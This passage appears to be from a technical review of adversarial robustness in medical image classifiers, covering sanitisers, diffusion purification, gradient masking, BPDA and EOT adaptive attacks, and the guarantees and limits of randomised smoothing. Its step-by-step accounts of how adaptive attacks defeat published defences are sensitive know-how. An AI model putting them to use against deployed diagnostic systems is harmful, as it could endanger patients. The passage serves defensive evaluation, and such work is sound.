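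Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is slow and cannot correct changes in colour. As with the uniform shift in the patch example, a picture that is slightly too bright or too pink still looks like a normal picture. Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure at 4.1 seconds per image on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and their own method at 1.1 seconds. Either is tolerable for a single chest X-ray, but purifying a 300-slice CT scan one slice at a time would take about 20.5 minutes with DiffPure and 5.5 minutes with Nguyen and colleagues' method.

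### The argument for sanitisation

The argument for all of these methods depends on three premises: that perturbations differ in kind from diagnostic signal, that $T$ removes the perturbation and keeps the signal, and that the attacker does not plan for $T$. Guo and colleagues listed similar goals, except that they wanted the defence to remain effective even against an attacker with information about it.

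There is good evidence that common attacks leave a recognisable trace. Huang and colleagues found perturbations concentrated in fine patterns, and Zhang and Gao could separate the JPEG coefficients that mostly carry perturbation from those that mostly carry content. Ma and colleagues found traces in medical images too, using simple detectors. But the attack budget limits only the size of a perturbation, not its shape. An attacker can use broad, smooth changes, which every filter in the patch example let through, or confine the changes to the lesion, as Li and colleagues' *LatAtk* does. The signal can also be fine, since a microcalcification is as fine a pattern as an image can contain. A defender therefore can't count on perturbation and signal differing in kind, because that difference depends on how current attacks work and on findings being large and soft-edged.

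Clean accuracy partly measures whether $T$ keeps the signal. The simple filters lowered the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' ImageNet model by two to four percentage points, which many users would accept. Guo and colleagues thought the accidental changes their transformations made to an image would do little harm, because they weren't designed to mislead the model. That is reasonable for a photograph of a dog, which has thousands of informative pixels. But if only a few pixels in a scan show disease, a transformation that accidentally deletes them does as much harm as an attacker who deletes them.

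Medical images should be easier to clean than everyday photographs because they vary far less. Radiographers position patients in standard ways and use similar equipment and exposures, so one frontal chest X-ray looks much like another. A generative model therefore has less variety to learn and should be better at recognising what doesn't belong. This advantage is plausible for findings that change the shape of something large, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. It is much less plausible for microcalcifications, or for the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of diabetic eye disease, because these lesions occupy few pixels and the model could mistake them for perturbations. Konz and Mazurowski also found high label sharpness in radiology, which makes a small accidental change to the image more likely to change the diagnosis.

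A sanitiser that erases only the smallest lesions may barely change average accuracy. A better test would run clean images through $T$ and report, for each lesion size, the share of diseased patients the model still detects. If that share falls sharply for small lesions, the sanitiser is unsuitable for screening, however well it blocks attacks.

The weakest premise is that the attacker doesn't know the transformation. Guo and colleagues gave their attacker the model's weights but not the transformation. Xu and colleagues made a similar assumption in their accuracy tests, and advised against using a single squeezer as a defence because an attacker who knows the rounding rule can place pixels on either side of its threshold. Meng and Chen reported that an attacker who knew MagNet's weights could defeat its reconstruction every time, and Salman and colleagues write that stronger attacks soon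 broke the early input transformations. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a hospital, where the people with a motive to alter images may work with the system every day. A query-based attacker doesn't need to know that $T$ exists, because the attack uses the outputs of $f(T(x))$ and so adjusts to the sanitiser automatically.

Later work on diffusion purification mostly tests against attackers who know the defence, but the results are hard to reconcile. For the same standard set of attacks on ImageNet, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Huang and colleagues reported 68.9% robust accuracy in 2025, while Nguyen and colleagues claimed a record in 2026 with 44.2%. Some of the gap could come from different classifiers or from differences in how well each attack followed gradients through the purifier.

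## Adaptive attacks and what they reveal about sanitisers

Most of the good results for rounding, filtering and compression come from static attacks, in which the attacker ignores the sanitiser $T$. An adaptive attacker designs the perturbation to work on the defended system $f(T(x))$. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A sanitiser has no secret key, so under this rule the attacker knows everything about it except any random numbers it draws afresh for each image.

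*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, had to pick a requested product from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, which people can see. When the attacker knew the model but not the defence, JPEG compression at quality 60 kept accuracy at 40.0% on 60 attacked pages. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker optimised the perturbation through the compression. For a defence that added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

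An attacker doesn't need to know the exact JPEG quality setting. In another test, Lin and colleagues attacked photographs containing text with a budget of 8/255, then measured accuracy with JPEG compression at quality 20 against the most damaging of a set of perturbations. Accuracy was 70.6% when the set included a perturbation built to survive JPEG at qualities between 60 and 95, and fell to 58.5% when they added one built for qualities between 10 and 95. A hospital that keeps its compression setting secret therefore loses part of the benefit once attackers guess that it compresses images.

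### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask the gradient without removing the model's errors. The gradient may be missing or wrong, it may be random, or it may vanish or explode in a very long computation.

As a pixel gets brighter, its rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the slope of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. PGD multiplies the classifier's gradient by this slope, gets zero and leaves the image unchanged. An evaluator who runs PGD this way will record a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

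Four-bit rounding gives little protection. Its levels are 17 apart, so if the attacker adds 4 to every pixel, 4 of every 17 possible intensities cross a rounding boundary and jump by 17. When intensities are evenly spread, the average rise after rounding is 17 × 4/17 = 4, the same as the attacker added. Rounding concentrates the change in fewer pixels without reducing the total, so a linear score shifts as far as before on average. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues' model had only 4% accuracy with four-bit rounding under the iterative BIM attack, even though that attack was static.

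An attacker who knows the rounding rule can use a perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 norm. If each pixel can change by at most one grey level, only one intensity in 17 can cross a rounding boundary in the direction the attacker wants, so the attacker can change only those pixels. The average effect on the score is the same, but the ℓ2 norm is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about a quarter, of what it would be if every pixel moved.

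Random cropping and random masks cause a different problem, because the gradient from one draw applies to a crop or mask that the system won't use again. Diffusion purifiers add another problem, because one that calls a network a hundred times behaves like an extremely deep network, in which the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

### Attacking through a step that has no gradient

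The standard test for a sanitiser without a usable gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA. The attacker runs the real sanitiser on the way forward, so the loss is the one the defended system actually incurs, and replaces the sanitiser with a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient. Most sanitisers return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which has a slope of 1:

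$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(T(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)} .$$

The attacker sanitises the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the sanitised image and applies it to the unsanitised one. For example, four-bit rounding turns a pixel value of 109 into 102, and the rounding function's true slope there is zero. If the classifier's loss rises with brightness, BPDA still moves the pixel to 110, which also rounds to 102, and then to 111, which rounds to 119. Two steps of one grey level each have then changed the classifier's input by 17 levels.

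Individual BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the real sanitiser with the substitute on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

If the identity function is a poor substitute, the attacker can train a better one. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to imitate each compression method they attacked except JPEG, for which earlier researchers had already written a version with smooth rounding.

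Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable for attacking a purifier that runs a long optimisation. The attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, and searches over $z$. Suppose the purifier replaces each scan with the nearest image that a generative model can produce. The attacker then searches the generative model's images for one that is within the perturbation budget and that the classifier gets wrong. Purification can't correct such an image, because the purifier returns it unchanged.

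### Averaging over the defence's randomness

A random sanitiser $T_r$ depends on random numbers $r$, such as the position of a crop. An attacker who knows the range of possible crops, but not which one will come next, can use expectation over transformation, EOT. This method averages the gradient over $n$ independent draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(f(T_r(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(T_{r_i}(x)),y\big).$$

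Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 0.1 across random draws, with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, so PGD moves the pixel in an almost random direction. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and averaging 400 gives it 98% of the time. Randomness therefore means the attack needs more computation, but does not make it impossible. If the random step also lacks a gradient, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

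Attackers don't even need EOT to break many random sanitisers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most of them vary too little to withstand standard PGD. PGD already uses a new random draw at every step, so a long run of small steps averages over the randomness much as EOT does.

They also argue that training can weaken these defences. A classifier that has never seen randomly transformed images loses accuracy on them, so developers often train it to give the same answer whichever transformation is drawn. But if $f(T_r(x))$ hardly depends on the random draw $r$, a perturbation that works for one draw will tend to work for others. Gao and colleagues found that such defences became less effective as the classifier became less sensitive to the transformation. The training that restores clean accuracy therefore removes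 the source of the apparent robustness. This is a serious problem for clinical use, which requires high clean accuracy.

Some defenders have tried to build sanitisers that defeat BPDA and EOT. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, set out four requirements: the sanitiser must preserve the classifier's answer, change the image considerably, be random and have no gradient. The second requirement makes the identity function a poor substitute for the sanitiser in BPDA. They met the requirements by combining compression with random resizing and padding, or with randomly dropping and displacing pixels. They reported that attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with EOT.

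That figure covers targeted attacks only. Qiu and colleagues wrote that untargeted attacks could be handled in the same way, but didn't test them. Their requirements also address only attacks that use gradients, which query-based attacks don't need. They invited others to design adaptive attacks against their method, which is the right next step because the defence's stated purpose is to obstruct two particular techniques.

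### What was left of published defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences whose developers claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge, and excluded those with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had set.

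| Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks | Images | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005, ℓ2 per pixel | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Recoding pixel values as discrete codes | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 0% |
| Purification, pixel-by-pixel generative model | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 9% |
| Purification, generative adversarial network | Handwritten digits | 0.005, ℓ2 per pixel | 55% |
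| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, ℓ∞ | 47% |

The ℓ2 budgets in the table are root-mean-square changes per pixel, so 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels. With Guo and colleagues' transformations, accuracy was 30 to 60% against static attacks but 0% against these adaptive ones. The defence using a generative adversarial network kept 55% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle offers no protection, and that the theoretically best attack failed only because the network reproduced images imperfectly. The two defences that didn't rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not invalidate Mądry and colleagues' original claims.

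Testing defences with adaptive attacks became normal practice after 2018, but defences tested this way could still be broken. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13. In most cases, the defended model did no better than an undefended one. The developers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

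Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for a wrong answer, so even maximising it perfectly could miss a successful attack. Others had wrongly left a preprocessing step out of the attack. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Many defenders had also claimed that their method worked better when combined with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone.

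"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. A statement that a sanitiser "withstood adaptive attacks" therefore means little without a description of what the attackers tried. The paper doesn't dismiss the ideas behind the defences it examines, since some versions of them might add robustness.

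### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purification is hard to evaluate because it is random and runs over many steps. Nie and colleagues first reported robust accuracy of about 71% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that runs without tuning. Storing the results of every purification step, as ordinary gradient computation requires, would have taken too much memory, so they estimated the gradient with a numerical method that retraces the process.

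Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient directly through a shortened version of the purifier and combined PGD with EOT. This better measurement of the same defence lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 24 points, to about 47%, on the same dataset and with the same budget. Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier, but Räber and colleagues point out that they tested it only with the attack they had used on DiffPure and did not design a new one for it.

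*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) addressed both the length of the purification process and the memory needed to attack it. It disrupts the image's reconstruction at intermediate steps, so the useful gradient doesn't have to travel through the whole process, and it saves memory by recomputing intermediate results in segments instead of storing them all. Compared with earlier attacks, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by more than 10 on ImageNet at 4/255.

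*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) found errors in how earlier evaluators had computed gradients, and objected to purifying each attacked image only once during testing. If a perturbed scan gets past the purifier on 20% of random draws, a single test will usually count the defence as successful, but an attacker who can submit the scan ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Kassis and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several purified copies reduced this risk, but they also designed perturbations that defeated the vote.

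Newer purifiers make part of the evaluation easier. Nguyen and colleagues use fewer than 38 steps, compared with 1,000 in older designs, so an attacker can compute the gradient through the whole process. They report 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, about two points above the previous best they cite, and state that this result doesn't depend on gradient masking. But they also conjecture that extra noise helps by deceiving attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which is close to describing random gradients. Until someone outside the team designs an attack for this purifier, the figure is best treated as an upper bound.

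A recent web-page test by Lin and colleagues compared diffusion purifiers with sanitisers that need less compute. Their undefended model chose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages. A four-step purifier called DC-4 kept accuracy at 87.5% when the attacker didn't know about it and 57.5% when the attacker did. A variant that added more noise to most of the page scored 89.2% and 80.8% under the same two conditions, but it reduced accuracy on untouched pages by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for DC-4. Lin and colleagues describe all of these adaptive results as upper bounds. Even so, diffusion purification did far better than JPEG, which scored 8.3% under the same kind of attack, so it probably offers more than gradient masking, though how much more is still unclear.

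### Defences that remain hard to attack

Some compression-based sanitisers have also held up better than expected from past results. Räber and colleagues tested learned compression models, which are networks trained to encode an image in less data and then reconstruct it. The models differ in realism, or how closely their output as a whole resembles natural images. If the texture of a tree's leaves is lost in compression, a realistic model generates plausible leaves, while a less realistic one produces a blur. Two of the models, CRDR and MRIC, have an adjustable realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could vary realism within the same network.

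| ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet in Räber and colleagues' attacks | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

To get around possible gradient masking, Räber and colleagues used BPDA with the identity and with the trained U-Net, attacked the compression model alone to make it distort images, and attacked a high-realism model using gradients from the same network at other realism settings. If masking were the whole explanation, one of these methods should have restored the attack's strength. High-realism models remained harder to attack, and Räber and colleagues concluded that realism itself provides some robustness. The evidence for MRIC is less complete, because they attacked it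 only with PGD.

The results support the defence but do not prove that it works. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails. Räber and colleagues ran PGD for 10 iterations by default, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Longer attacks could lower the reported accuracy considerably. Even the best model got 61% of images wrong at 4/255. As with diffusion purification, a realistic model could also invent plausible tissue on a scan.

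### Smoothing that looked sound

The gap between static and adaptive results also appears when the defence averages over noisy copies. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked the confidence scores of vision-language models, which a system can use to decide whether to accept the model's answer or refer the case to a person. Their attacker changes the image by at most 8/255 and must leave the model's answer unchanged while lowering the score for correct answers and raising it for wrong ones.

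The damage was measured by AUC, here the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. One score, computed by a small classifier from the model's internal activity, was then smoothed using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. GQA and POPE in the table are two sets of questions about images.

| AUC of the smoothed confidence score | No attack | Static attack | Adaptive attack with EOT |
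|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA model, GQA questions | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA model, POPE questions | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL model, GQA questions | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

Under the adaptive attack, the system was much more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, although the static results had suggested that smoothing almost solved the problem. On LLaVA and GQA, smoothing raised the AUC under attack by only 0.057, from 0.143 to 0.200, and lowered it by 0.043 on clean images.

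Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on two of their four models and made no claim about the others. The attack targeted a confidence score, so the result doesn't show that smoothing fails to protect the model's answer. It also doesn't conflict with the proofs behind randomised smoothing, which concern the class predicted most often under noise and hold only within a stated distance of the original input.

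Simple sanitisers performed poorly even in static tests, where the attacks were not adapted to them. After four-bit rounding, the attacker could still move the score over a median of 96% of the original range, and in some cases over a wider range than before. With JPEG compression at quality 50, the median was 48%, but the compression also changed a median of 17% of the model's own answers.

### Warning signs of a weak evaluation

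Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. One is that a one-step attack such as FGSM does more damage than an iterated one such as PGD. With the same budget, PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, as it did against Ma and colleagues' melanoma classifier, so a worse result would suggest that PGD had got stuck.

Another sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since an attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found an example when they used a separate model to check answers. On clean images, the checker's AUC was 0.754. An attack that only queried its score lowered this to 0.611, but an attack with full access to its gradient lowered it only to 0.744. The gradient attack was weaker because the researchers computed the gradient using a version of the checker's preprocessing that differed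 from the real one by up to 0.144. They reported the problem and excluded that model from their main white-box average.

Random search should also do worse than a gradient attack. If PGD finds no perturbation that fools the model but one of 100,000 random perturbations within the budget does, the gradient is misleading.

Varying the perturbation budget provides two more checks on an attack. First, robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Second, a much larger budget should lower robust accuracy sharply, and an unlimited one should reduce it to zero. An ℓ∞ budget of 128/255 is a useful intermediate point because it lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has to give every patient the same answer, so on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients,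 accuracy above 50% at that budget means the attack has failed.

Lin and colleagues tested DC-4 on ten web pages with increasing perturbation budgets. Its accuracy was 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255, and 30% at 128/255. With so few pages, the five-point rise could be chance. But tripling the budget from 8/255 to 24/255 should have helped the attacker, and there is no sign that it did.

An evaluation can pass all five checks and still be wrong. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five checks miss some cases (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

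An attack may also have stopped too early. When Lin and colleagues extended their attack from 60 to 180 iterations and added a restart, DC-4's accuracy on 20 pages fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, and the accuracy of a purifier with one fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%. Evaluators can detect this by plotting accuracy against the number of iterations and continuing the attack until the curve is flat.

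## How randomised smoothing works and where its guarantee ends

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and a theorem gives a distance within which no perturbation can change that vote. Testing with attacks can't provide this guarantee, however long the tests run, because a better attack may exist. The theorem holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the noise level, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. But the distance is short, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vote is correct.

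### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier $f$, which can be any model that returns a class. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that the base classifier $f$ predicts most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel. Only the predicted labels are counted, so a low-confidence prediction of pneumonia counts as much as a high-confidence one.

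Earlier researchers had proved that such a vote resists small perturbations, but their guarantees were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest distance that the vote shares alone can justify. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the top class under noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with an ℓ2 norm below

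$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. In practice, defenders rarely estimate the runner-up separately. They assume that every vote the top class didn't get went to a single rival, which simplifies the certified radius to

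$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the top class's probability. With two classes this simplification loses nothing.

If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if $p$ stayed at 0.9, but $f$ usually makes more mistakes under stronger noise. If doubling $\sigma$ lowered $p$ to 0.7, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

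### Why the vote can't flip any sooner

The defender knows only that $f$ returns the top class on at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to $x$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The proof calculates the smallest share of the shifted copies that any $f$ consistent with this bound could still assign to the top class.

That number is smallest when the region where $f$ returns the top class holds a share $p$ of the old cloud but as little as possible of the new one. Such a region leaves out the points whose likelihood under the new cloud is highest relative to the old. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this relative likelihood rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$ and doesn't change at right angles to it. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues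 prove this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions apart.

Only the direction of $\delta$ now matters, so the problem has one dimension. For a share $p$ of the old cloud to lie behind the boundary, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$. Moving the cloud by $\|\delta\|_2$ brings its centre that much closer to the boundary, and the top class keeps a share of

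$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The top class's guaranteed share of the votes after a perturbation $\delta$ exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is its share on the unperturbed input and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves the top class at least 75% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 could reduce its share to about half.

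The worst-case $f$ is a linear classifier, and smoothing a linear classifier changes none of its answers. In the earlier linear X-ray model, with 50,176 weights of absolute size 0.01, the patient whose score was −1 is 1/2.24, or 0.45, from the boundary. With $\sigma=0.5$, about 81% of noisy copies score below zero and the certificate is 0.45, exactly the true distance. An attack of one grey level per pixel has a length of 0.88 and flips the smoothed model as easily as the original, so smoothing has not made this model more robust. Deep networks can gain more, because their boundaries are uneven and the vote averages out narrow regions of a wrong class that extend close to the image.

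The vote share alone cannot prove a larger radius, because for every longer perturbation there is some $f$ with the same vote share that fails. The actual $f$ may well withstand longer perturbations, so the radius is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

### Counting the votes

For a deep network, nobody can calculate the top class's probability exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps:

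1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The second step must use new copies because a class may win a small vote by chance, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share.

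More samples tighten the bound. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the candidate, $p$ is 0.87 and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, $p$ is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. In either case, an unlucky draw of noise can make the radius too large in up to one certificate in a thousand, so a hospital that certified 50,000 scans a year could expect up to 50 such errors.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. A class with probability $p$ wins all $n$ votes with probability $p^n$, so after $n$ unanimous votes the lower bound on $p$, at 99.9% confidence, is the value at which $p^n=0.001$. For 100,000 votes that bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8 standard deviations of the Gaussian noise.

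| Unanimous votes | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence | The same with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Ten times the computation therefore adds about half a $\sigma$ to the largest distance that can be certified. To certify much larger distances, the defender has to use more noise.

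A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the two leading classes and abstains unless the gap is statistically significant. With 100 copies, two classes and a 0.1% error rate, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate from 100,000 took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card.

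An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. A perturbation just shorter than $R$ can't change the majority but may bring the vote close to even, and the system will then often give no answer. In a clinic, enough abstentions would send the whole queue back to the radiologists. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a comfortable lead. In the example with $p=0.9$, the top class is guaranteed at least 75% of the votes only for perturbations shorter than 0.30.

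### What the radius means in pixels

On a 224 × 224 greyscale image with intensities from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 163 grey levels out of 255 if only one pixel changes. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 50,176 pixels, each can move by only 0.64/224, or about 0.73 of a grey level. An 8-bit image can't record a change smaller than one grey level, so changing every pixel by even that much exceeds the certified radius.

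A change of 8/255 in every pixel, a standard budget in computer vision, has an ℓ2 length of about 7.0. Certifying that length with $p=0.9$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 5.5, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, $\sigma$ would have to be 1.8, and no classifier could be expected to read a scan under that much noise. Certification is feasible for the smallest budgets. A classifier that gave the same answer in 96% of the votes at $\sigma=0.5$ would have a radius of about 0.88, the ℓ2 length of Ma and colleagues' 1/255 budget.

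Changing the noise distribution can't close the gap. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that when every pixel gets independent noise from the same distribution, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for an image with $d$ pixels, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) removed the independence assumption in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They showed that any noise that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the pixels.

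This happens because the attacker's changes add up across the pixels while independent noise mostly cancels, which is also why linear models are easy to attack. If $f$ compares the sum of all the pixels with a threshold, an attack of 8/255 per pixel shifts that sum 14 times as far as noise with $\sigma=0.5$ typically does, so the noise is too small to mask the attack.

Cohen and colleagues argued that higher resolution helps because a larger image stays recognisable under stronger noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into 16, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so the defender can use four times the $\sigma$ and get four times the ℓ2 radius. But $\sqrt d$ also grows fourfold, so the guaranteed change per pixel stays the same. The argument also assumes that the diagnosis was visible at 56 × 56. A microcalcification that fills one pixel of the larger image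 has no neighbouring copies to average, so stronger noise hides it.

These impossibility results apply to certificates that must hold for every $f$ with a given vote share. A defender who measures something more about $f$ can do better. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second, truncated kind of noise. Its developers proved that the ℓ2 radius can then grow with $\sqrt d$, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as $d$ increases, but the second set of samples requires more computation. A different type of noise works well against attacks that change few pixels or fields, and its discrete versions matter for tables of patient data.

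### Getting the base classifier to cope with noise

The theorem makes no assumption about how a developer trained $f$, but a classifier that fails on noisy images gets a useless certificate. At $\sigma=0.5$ on the greyscale X-ray, the noise has a typical length of 112, about 175 times the certified radius of 0.64. Ordinary networks are not trained on such noisy images. When Salman and colleagues smoothed a standard ResNet-50 without adapting it to noise, its accuracy on untouched ImageNet photographs was 12%. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, meaning the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least 0.5, was 4%.

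Cohen and colleagues address this by training $f$ on noisy images with the same $\sigma$, which gave 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Adding adversarial training, or rewarding consistent answers across noisy copies, later raised this to 57%. All of these methods need a specially trained model, so a hospital with a finished product can't use them.

In denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues put a trained denoiser $D$ in front of an unchanged classifier $f$ and take the vote over $f(D(x+\eta))$. The theorem treats the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier, so an attacker who targets the denoiser cannot change the prediction within the certified radius, a protection that sanitisers lack. Denoising is also easier than sanitising, because the defender knows the exact type and strength of the noise.

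Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Training it only to reproduce the clean pixels worked less well than training it to preserve the classifier's answer. The second objective needs classifier gradients, which a substitute classifier can supply. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4% to 33% with access to the classifier's weights and to 31% without, so a buyer who can only submit images gets nearly the same certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues also tested the method on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

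Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that someone else had already trained. They had to match the two kinds of noise. If a diffusion model keeps a share $\bar\alpha_t$ of the image's variance at step $t$, the matching step is the one where

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

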